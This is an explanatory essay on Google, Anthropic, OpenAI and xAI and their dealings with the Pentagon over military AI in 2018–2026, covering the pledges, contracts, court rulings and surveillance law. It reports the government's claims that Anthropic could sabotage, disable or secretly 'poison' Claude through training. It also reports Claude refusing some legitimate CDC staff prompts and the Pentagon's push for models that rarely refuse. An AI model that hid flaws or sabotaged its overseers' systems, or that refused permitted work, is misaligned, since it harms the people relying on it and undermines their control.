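Google later found ways to sell to armed forces and police without changing the text of its pledge. When employees asked Pichai in 2020 to stop selling software to police, the company replied that it was supplying generally available platforms, Fortune (2020) reported. In December 2022, Google won a share of the $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract that replaced JEDI.

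The longest dispute was over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract that Google and Amazon won in 2021 to supply cloud computing to Israel's government, including its military. Google said the work was "not directed at highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads relevant to weapons", in a statement quoted by Fortune (2024). A spokesperson had earlier said that most of the people campaigning against Nimbus did not work at Google, in a statement reproduced by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. But Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that the contract supplies AI tools to Israel's leading weapons manufacturers as well as its military.

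Read literally, the pledge gave Google a reasonable defence. It had promised not to "design or deploy" AI for weapons, and a company that rents out general-purpose computing does not design whatever its customer builds. But in the same document Google also promised to evaluate the likely uses of its products and to work to limit harmful ones. Whether a product was general-purpose or custom was only one of four factors it said it would weigh, yet over Nimbus Google treated supplying a general-purpose product as close to an exemption.

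In 2024 nearly 200 workers at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, signed a letter urging Google to end its military contracts. The signatories, about 5 percent of DeepMind's staff, argued that military use of their technology broke Google's own principles, according to a TIME report quoted in Slashdot's *Workers at Google DeepMind Push Company to Drop Military Contracts*. Both sides still accepted the 2018 principles but disagreed over what they covered. Settling such a dispute can strengthen a norm, but Google had no independent body to do that, so management's interpretation prevailed each time.

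Objecting also became riskier for Google's workers. In April 2024 Google fired some workers who belonged to No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign against Nimbus. Eddie Hatfield, an engineer whom Google had already fired over a protest, told TIME in *Google Workers Revolt Over $1.2 Billion Contract With Israel* that he thought the company wanted "to cause a kind of chilling effect".

### The repeal of February 2025

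On 4 February 2025 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president, announced new AI principles in Google's *Responsible AI*. Google replaced all four entries under "applications we will not pursue" with three general aims, called bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Hassabis and Manyika did not mention the deletion. When the news agency AFP asked about it, a spokesperson referred reporters back to the same post, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025).

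The new text kept the balancing test but dropped all the red lines. In 2018, Google had applied the test to risky technologies that it had not ruled out. After the repeal, it applied the test to everything, so a weapon could pass if Google thought the benefits were large enough.

Hassabis and Manyika gave two main reasons. AI had become a general-purpose technology that billions of people used, and governments and standards bodies had published frameworks that companies could now follow. They also described a global competition for leadership in AI, said that "democracies should lead", and wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to build AI that "supports national security".

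The argument about democracies is serious, because democracies could end up weaker if their best companies refuse to build military AI while authoritarian states build it. But the 2018 text already allowed Google to work with democratic armed forces in many areas. The argument might justify dropping the weapons clause, but it is much harder to see how it justifies dropping the surveillance clause, since a democracy does not need surveillance that violates international norms to lead. The point about general-purpose technology would support a narrower pledge, perhaps one limited to products Google builds for a particular customer, rather than no pledge.

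EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) called on the company to honour its earlier commitments. *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, concluded that Google had replaced a clear refusal with an "almost meaningless reference to human rights". The centre accepted that Google wanted to stay competitive and asked it to explain which safeguards would replace the pledge.

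In January 2026 Hassabis told staff that Google was "leaning more" into defence and national security work, according to a Business Insider report reposted by Claw Times. Tom Lue, a DeepMind vice-president, told them the "north star" was whether the benefits substantially exceeded the risks. Hassabis also said that "nothing's changed about our principles". In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Alex Turner contrasts that claim with the deletion of the pledge, which Hassabis had announced himself.

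### The drone swarm contest

Google nevertheless pulled out of at least one weapons project after the repeal. Early in 2026 it entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop technology for commanding drone swarms by voice. Software would turn a spoken word such as "left" into instructions for the drones, and later stages included "target-related awareness and sharing" and "launch to termination". The Pentagon selected Google's proposal, among others, but the company withdrew on 11 February.

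Google withdrew from the Pentagon's drone swarm contest after an internal ethics review, according to records described in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing". It later told Bloomberg that it wanted to focus on projects where its models were most effective, and did not address questions about the review. Several employees who had worked on the entry were disappointed, according to UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, which republished the report.

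The review probably mattered, although the published details do not prove that it decided the outcome. If it did, some people at Google were still treating weapons as off limits a year after the company had deleted its pledge. This was a weaker restraint than the pledge, because Google kept the review and its reasons private and outsiders could not hold the company to them. A firm rule against weapons work might also have stopped Google from entering the contest. OpenAI, Palantir and Elon Musk's xAI stayed in. Anthropic had also applied, after judging that the project did not cross its own red line on fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon did not select it.

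### Staff leverage in 2018 and 2026

By April 2026 Google was negotiating to put Gemini, its flagship AI model, on the Pentagon's classified networks. On 27 April more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents, urged Pichai to refuse, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They argued that Google could not see or stop harmful uses on a classified network. Bloomberg reported the appeal shortly after noon in Washington in *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Google signed the contract at 4 p.m. the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

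| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Drone video analysis, worth a few million dollars | Gemini on classified networks, for any lawful government purpose |
| Stage when staff wrote | Seven months after Google signed | During negotiations |
| Signatures | More than 3,100, later over 4,000 | More than 600, later about 1,000 |
| Google's response | It let the contract lapse and published principles | It signed the same day |

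Google defended the contract by saying it was giving the Pentagon access to its models, not building custom ones. It had drawn the same distinction for Nimbus, and the distinction also fits the drone swarm withdrawal, since voice control for a swarm is a product for one military use. The Next Web objects that the distinction may mean little on a classified network, where the Pentagon can use a general-purpose model to help plan an attack and Google cannot see that use.

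Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, asked current and former employees why they had lost influence. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, pointed to layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry. The signatures are consistent with her explanation. Even the later total of about 1,000 was a quarter of the 2018 figure, although the workforce had roughly doubled, and a third of the initial signatories stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation.

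Fear of losing a job is a weaker explanation for Google's senior AI researchers, because rival laboratories are eager to hire them. Several of the company's top researchers have left for competitors, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Turner, then a DeepMind research scientist, thought Google would barely notice if a hundred engineers quit but might listen to a few people it could not replace. No senior researcher is publicly known to have threatened to leave before Google signed.

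Laura Nolan also said that after Maven, Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organise. A DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan that some colleagues had not heard of the 2026 letter, and that Google had never clearly told employees about the contract. This probably explains some of the gap in signatures. It doesn't explain why Google signed the contract, because the company did so within hours of the letter's publication, without waiting for more signatures.

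Beatrice Nolan writes that Google could argue that other companies had accepted the same terms, an argument it did not have over Maven. OpenAI and xAI had already signed, and Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon agreed to similar contracts. Google said it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium", according to IBTimes UK's *Google Brushes Off Staff Revolt Over 'Proudly' Signing Trump Pentagon AI Deal*. But Google also had rivals in 2018, when Amazon and Microsoft dominated government cloud computing, and it still gave up Maven.

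The bigger change was that refusing had become riskier. Two months before Google signed, the Pentagon had cut ties with Anthropic for refusing similar terms, then labelled it a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with defence contractors. Google had suffered no comparable punishment when it gave up Maven, a small contract, in 2018, but by 2026 it had far more military business to lose. In March, according to the New York Times, some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven. The 2018 protest had made Google look unreliable to a customer it now wanted, which gave management another reason not to back down again.

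Staff continued to oppose the contract after Google signed it. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced it, and resigned in October. Collins (2026) reports in *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* that a Google director had resigned in June over the company's Pentagon contracts. According to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), the BBC spoke in October to several DeepMind workers who had recently resigned or were leaving. None of these departures is known to have changed the contract.

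In May, DeepMind workers in Britain asked Google to recognise two unions for about 1,000 staff. They wanted the 2018 pledge restored, an independent ethics body, and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds, according to Beatrice Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026). The union said that 98 percent of its DeepMind members who voted had backed the request, while Google stressed that staff as a whole had not voted. An independent body would address the weakness that the Nimbus dispute exposed, because someone other than management would decide what the pledge covered. One DeepMind researcher said staff leverage meant "making the cost to continue these controversial projects high enough" that Google would drop them.

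## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

When Google signed its classified contract in April 2026, its managers had already seen what could happen to a company that refused. In late February Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had rejected much the same "any lawful use" terms. Within a week President Donald Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had designated the company a supply chain risk. That designation is a finding that a supplier's products endanger national security systems, and it shuts the supplier out of Pentagon contracts. Anthropic sued in two federal courts, won in San Francisco in August and lost in Washington in September.

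### Two limits the company could not enforce

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Federal judge Rita Lin recounted this history, mostly from undisputed facts, in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

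Anthropic restricts its commercial models by training them to follow certain values, running software that detects harmful requests and can sometimes step in, and making customers agree to a usage policy. Claude Gov had looser limits. Its monitoring software only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic could not read, and its usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The policy always barred "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

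Both limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. An officer could have broken either limit without the company finding out.

The Pentagon accepted this arrangement for about two years. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million over two years. One known problem arose at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude refused some prompts from staff using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government on a fix. The government's lawyers later cited the episode repeatedly.

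### From negotiation to ultimatum

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new use for Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". The dispute therefore predated Hegseth's strategy memo of 9 January 2026, which turned that demand into a rule for every AI contract in a passage headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

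Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and mass surveillance. From early December to early March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. He also published an essay in January calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the press quoted Hegseth as saying the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

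The dispute worsened over a question about a raid abroad. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in the sensitive operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), news reports filed in court by Anthropic identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the 3 January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

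Accounts of the executive's question differ. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Lin found no evidence showing whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability to do the job, the law or something else, and Michael named nothing the company had done to stop the use. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. The D.C. Circuit majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) described the episode as a dispute over whether the contract barred the operation, which it said left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed. That description fits poorly with Michael's memo, in which he wrote that the existing terms "clearly permitted" the use.

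Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", according to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats seem hard to reconcile when applied to the same product, and Lin later counted this against the government.

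Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted.

Trump posted his order at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also forbade any company that does business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have barred a company that supplied the military with boots from using Claude to write its advertisements. Agencies with no military role, including the Federal Housing Finance Agency, began ending their use of Claude the same day.

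Michael's four-page risk memo is dated Monday 2 March, one business day after Hegseth's post. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. That morning Michael, who had called the company "a hostile party" in his memo, emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The arguments over the two limits

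Amodei gave a different reason for each limit. He opposed autonomous weapons because Anthropic's testing had persuaded him that Claude was not yet reliable enough for them, and a mistake could be grave. Language models sometimes produce answers that their makers never intended, and the danger grows when a model acts with little or no supervision.

Amodei's argument against mass surveillance was that AI makes possible forms of it that existing law "was not written to address", so a promise to stay within the law protects Americans less than it seems to. For example, a rule that lets an analyst read one person's public posts might also let a model read everybody's and compile a file on each of them, which no legislature had in mind because no agency had the staff to do it. Amodei also warned that Claude could collect more about Americans than its user intended.

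The Pentagon's main answer was that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations go ahead. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over the military, and said the military's fate belonged to the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives". The argument is serious because Congress can change surveillance law if it is out of date, and voters can remove members of Congress but not Amodei. Its weakness is that Congress had not changed the law, and the Pentagon wanted the models immediately.

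The think tank lawyer Joel Thayer made a calmer version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that commanders face real uncertainty when the supplier of a critical AI system keeps control over lawful uses. Thayer also submitted the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the Washington case. Fifteen supported Anthropic, from groups that included retired senior officers and employees of OpenAI and Google.

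Anthropic had little practical ability to exercise a veto, since it could neither monitor nor interrupt the Pentagon's use of Claude. Michael based his claim that it wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain" on a meeting on 4 December 2025. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said there that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to request an exception to a red line. Lin regarded this as an offer of flexibility. A commander might prefer a flat ban, because it is easier to plan around than the outcome of a phone call. If Michael's account is right, the red line was not absolute, since Anthropic was willing to consider exceptions case by case.

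Michael's second argument was that Anthropic might sabotage the service. He wrote that it could "disable its technology" or alter Claude's behaviour in the middle of a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed a red line. The government could not support this claim. It did not answer Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot reach a model after delivery, and by 24 March Michael had stopped making the claim. The government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic could quietly "poison" the next version of Claude during training.

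That fear is more plausible, because companies use training to shape what a model will and won't do. But the Pentagon decides when to install each version and tests it first, and the government had no evidence that the tests would miss tampering. Passing a test does not prove that a model has no hidden flaws, but this is true of every supplier's model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. In Lin's view, the government's only remaining objection specific to Anthropic was that it no longer trusted the company.

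### One company, two designations

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. Section 3252, which Congress passed in 2010, lets the defense secretary keep a risky supplier out of national security systems. Section 4713, the key provision of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets the head of an agency bar a supplier from providing information technology to that agency, including as a subcontractor. All challenges under the 2018 law must go to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to sue twice. It filed both suits on 9 March.

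| | San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 (2010) | Section 4713 (2018) |
| Who might pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | sabotage, maliciously add functions "or otherwise subvert" a system | sabotage, maliciously add functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
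| Notice to the company | Due before the designation | Afterwards was soon enough |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything, rejecting only one of its main claims, that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers. She read the 2010 law as aimed at covert acts such as hacking, and found that Anthropic had not acted covertly because it stated its terms openly. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. The law required him to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered, but the six identical letters he sent discussed none. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. The government admitted that no law supported Hegseth's order to defence contractors to stop all business with Anthropic.

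Lin also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in breach of the First Amendment. She based this on statements by Hegseth, who had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael, who had listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. At oral argument she had asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

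The D.C. Circuit had already signalled a different view on 8 April, when it refused to suspend the 2018-law designation while the case went on. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains AI in wartime, the trade publication MeriTalk reported. At the 19 May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

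Katsas wrote the September opinion, and Rao joined it. The majority held that under the 2018 law a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive. It reasoned that Anthropic manipulates its product, as the law defines it, by training Claude to decline certain tasks, because a refusal could "deny" the Pentagon the product's function. The judges had no doubt that the company's intentions were good, but they wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They also rejected the argument that Anthropic cannot change a model after delivery, because each new version reflects the company's choices and the Pentagon cannot use AI that stays "trapped in amber".

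The two rulings are compatible on the definitions. A supplier that openly restricts its product might not be an adversary subverting a system, but might still count as a person manipulating a product. The D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. Together, the rulings allow the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling bars other agencies from enforcing Trump's ban and allows defence contractors to use Claude in the rest of their business.

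The two courts' findings on motive are much harder to reconcile. They read the same memo by Michael and reached opposite conclusions, partly because they considered different speech by Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit asked whether the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for supporting AI regulation, and found that it had acted because of the contract. Lin asked whether it had punished Anthropic for taking the contract dispute public.

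Hegseth's ultimatum supports the D.C. Circuit. He said in advance that refusing the term would bring the designation, which suggests that a quiet refusal might have had the same result. Lin's partial answer was that the government had told her it feared secret tampering whatever the contract said, so accepting the term would not have removed the supposed risk. Her conclusion is better supported for the wider measures, because a refused contract term can explain why the Pentagon dropped Claude, but not why a housing regulator did or why Hegseth tried to cut the company off from every military supplier.

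The courts also disagreed about notice. Lin relied on a ruling that the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier in favour of Hesai Technology, a firm the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. That ruling requires the government to warn a company and hear its reply before attaching such a label, unless the matter is urgent. In Anthropic's case the D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon had to move quickly. It added that any mistake was harmless, because Anthropic received the supporting documents on 19 March and objected, and Hegseth rejected the objection on 3 June. That reasoning favours an official who refuses to change his mind. The claim of urgency also seems inconsistent with a six-month phase-out, although the Pentagon could reasonably want to stop new purchases at once and replace existing systems slowly.

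### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government" at the May hearing, and she dissented in September. She and the majority disagreed over the word "manipulate", which Congress put at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Henderson argued that the other terms in the list limit the word to deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. Bot Mutiny quotes her as saying that the law did not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. The case summary in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* wrongly reports that she thought Anthropic met the definition.

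Henderson also warned that the next supplier would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. The majority's reading is broad. Every major AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, so each could be "manipulating" its product in the majority's sense. The law requires the secretary to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But the majority let Hegseth make "a clean break" rather than examine how each contractor used Claude, and a requirement applied that loosely will not restrain many secretaries.

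It is less clear than either side admitted whether the Pentagon needed the label. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to stop buying Claude under ordinary procurement rules. The government replied that those rules would not get Claude out of its contractors' work. Lin pointed to existing rules on subcontractors and noted that Michael's memo had never raised the problem, which suggests that the lawyers found this reason later.

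On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with earlier decisions (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier criticised the majority in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, complained that the ruling left contractors uncertain (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

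The full court had not decided by 20 November whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it probably would, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the court could rehear the case without reversing the ruling.

### Taking Claude out of military systems

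By 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer had ordered every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by early September. The officer also extended the ban to contractors. The Pentagon had just declared Anthropic a danger to its systems, yet it required the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, during an armed conflict.

Lin's preliminary injunction of 26 March suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the designation under the 2010 law. It did not keep Claude in use at the Pentagon, because Lin left the department free to change suppliers and the designation under the 2018 law stayed in force. It did help Anthropic elsewhere. When the government's lawyers later argued that the company had suffered no real harm because it had not yet lost its federal contracts, Lin replied that her injunction was the reason. It is unclear whether every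 military unit met the September deadline.

Parts of the government were adopting a newer Anthropic model during the same months. On 7 April the company announced Mythos, which it offered for defensive cybersecurity work, and ten days later Amodei held what Anthropic called productive talks at the White House. According to news reports from around that time, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, and NASA were starting to use it. The D.C. Circuit's deference to the Pentagon's judgment of the danger would be easier to accept if the Pentagon's own agencies had acted on that judgment.

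### What Anthropic kept

Anthropic has kept its two limits in its terms, at the risk of a large loss. It could have lost an agreement worth up to $200 million and, by its own estimate, billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if the full set of measures had taken effect. More than 100 business customers contacted it with worries about the designation. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The actual loss was probably much smaller than Anthropic had estimated. The government cited reports that Anthropic's revenue grew in the spring, although Lin gave them little weight because her injunction was already in force.

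Anthropic's red line failed to limit what the Pentagon does because the department could turn to other suppliers. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight other AI companies, some of which have written their own limits into their contracts. If the Pentagon wants a language model to choose targets or sift Americans' data, Anthropic's refusal means only that the model won't be Claude. The D.C. Circuit also allowed the department to treat a company that insists on such limits as a security risk. A statutory ban on fully autonomous weapons would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought.

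Anthropic's line was also narrow. The company allowed offensive cyber operations and applied to join the drone swarm contest that Google later quit. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that "today's technology" could not operate them safely. Much like Axon's argument in 2019, this was a case for waiting, and better models would weaken it. They would strengthen his objection to mass surveillance, because they could do more of what lawmakers failed to foresee.

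## The OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts with the Pentagon

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy barred customers from using its models for "military and warfare", a much broader red line than Anthropic's. OpenAI deleted those words without an announcement. On 27 February 2026, hours after Hegseth moved against Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Elon Musk's xAI had signed a similar contract days earlier, and Google followed in April. All three companies let the Pentagon use their models for any lawful purpose, but OpenAI and Google say they share the red lines that Anthropic refused to drop.

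### The 2025 contracts and "minimal refusal rates"

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI two-year contracts worth up to $200 million each, as Bowden reported in *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (2025). For AI work, the Pentagon favours "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the main federal purchasing rules. Poulson notes that these agreements are exempt from disclosure on the government's public spending website. Much of the public detail comes from a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit by the news site The Intercept.

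Biddle's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, that the lawsuit produced. The four companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". An amendment to OpenAI's contract, dated 27 February 2026, provides for company engineers to work inside the armed forces, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in each region. The amendment also has a section on "System Oversight", which the Pentagon blacked out completely. The released documents for Google and xAI contain no such section, but the government had not yet handed over those on their classified work, which may include one.

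An earlier version of OpenAI's amendment required the company to deliver "Mission Models" for national security work with "minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). The public version of ChatGPT refuses, for example, to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the phrase and the company rejected it. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then told The Intercept hours later to disregard the confirmation, and some days later said it was not the final version.

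On 6 February, both sides had signed a paper accepting an amendment with the same number, though more than one draft may have carried that number. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase appears in no "active" contract, which would also be true if a later version had replaced it. OpenAI goes further, saying it never agreed to such language. The 27 February version keeps the same heading, but the text underneath is redacted. The Pentagon asked for models that seldom refuse, whether or not OpenAI agreed to the language.

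### The 2026 terms side by side

None of the companies has published its full contract. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives excerpts, which the company posted on 28 February and extended on 2 March. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported Google's terms, citing a person familiar with the deal. Reuters said in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post that it could not verify them. The only information on xAI's deal is a defence official's confirmation of it and reporting that the company accepted the "all lawful use" standard, both in Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026).

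| | OpenAI, 28 February | OpenAI's additions, 2 March | Google, April | xAI, February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "All lawful purposes" | No change | "Any lawful government purpose" | "All lawful use" |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance without human oversight | Not public |
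| Weapons | No independent control of autonomous weapons where rules require human control | No change | "Should not be used for" autonomous weapons or target selection without human oversight | Not public |
| Safety filters | OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" | No change | Google must help adjust them on request | Not public |

Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, asked the Pentagon for a copy of the xAI agreement in March (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). By July she was asking for the text of all eight agreements that the Pentagon had announced in May. She complained that it had disclosed little about them except that they allowed "lawful operational use" (Warren, 2026).

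OpenAI made its March additions after a public backlash. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) explained that OpenAI's first excerpt restricted only the handling of "private information", which left out the location, browsing and financial data that brokers sell. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went back to Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Anthropic, to rework the contract. Altman conceded that the rushed deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The two sides had not formally signed the new wording when Axios saw it. In September OpenAI told Biddle that its signed agreement includes its red lines.

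### How a qualifier changes a promise

OpenAI's contract bars the Pentagon from using the company's models to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". No US statute bans autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon's directive requires only "appropriate" human judgment. Because the Pentagon writes that directive, its own policy determines how much the clause prohibits.

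The March text has a different weakness. It says the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, argues that the word "intentionally" may make compliance depend on how officials describe a task rather than on its effect. US intelligence agencies have long called data about Americans "incidental" when they collect it while looking for foreigners, even if they know in advance that they will get it. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* recalls that James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, denied at a 2013 Senate hearing that the National Security Agency (NSA) collected data on millions of Americans. When pressed, he added "Not wittingly". Documents that Edward Snowden leaked a few months later showed that the agency did so routinely.

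Google's wording is weaker still. The parties agree that its AI "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. According to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI says this signals that such uses would be unwelcome but does not make them a breach of contract. The agreement also denies Google "any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making".

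Google's duty to help adjust its safety filters whenever the government asks also removes a practical limit, because a filter can block a use even where the contract is vague. Some adjustment is reasonable, since filters designed for the public would probably block a soldier's questions about explosives. But no known term lets Google decline a request.

Anthropic's negotiators had fought over a similar phrase. The Pentagon offered to keep the ability to override or disable the AI "as appropriate", but Anthropic's lawyers saw those words as a loophole, according to *A Tale of Three Contracts* (thezvi, 2026). The Pentagon could decide, for instance, that an override was inappropriate because an enemy might hijack it.

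### What US law says about buying data

The Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant for a search, and in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court held that police normally need one to get a person's location history from a phone company. The court did not decide whether the government may buy similar records from a broker. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it buys smartphone location data and does not think it needs a warrant, according to Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*. The NSA confirmed in 2024 that it buys browsing data.

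Laperruque noted in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (2026) that, as of March 2026, no independent court had ruled on the government's purchases of bulk data and the executive branch had never published its legal reasoning. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune (2026) that the government could lawfully buy huge quantities of data and have AI analyse it, even if the result amounted to mass surveillance. An "all lawful uses" clause therefore probably permits such purchases and analysis, at least until a court rules otherwise.

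When asked whether the Pentagon could analyse commercial data at scale, Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, wrongly and publicly replied that it "has no legal authority to do this". A declassified 2022 report by the office of the director of national intelligence had already described the Pentagon collecting such data.

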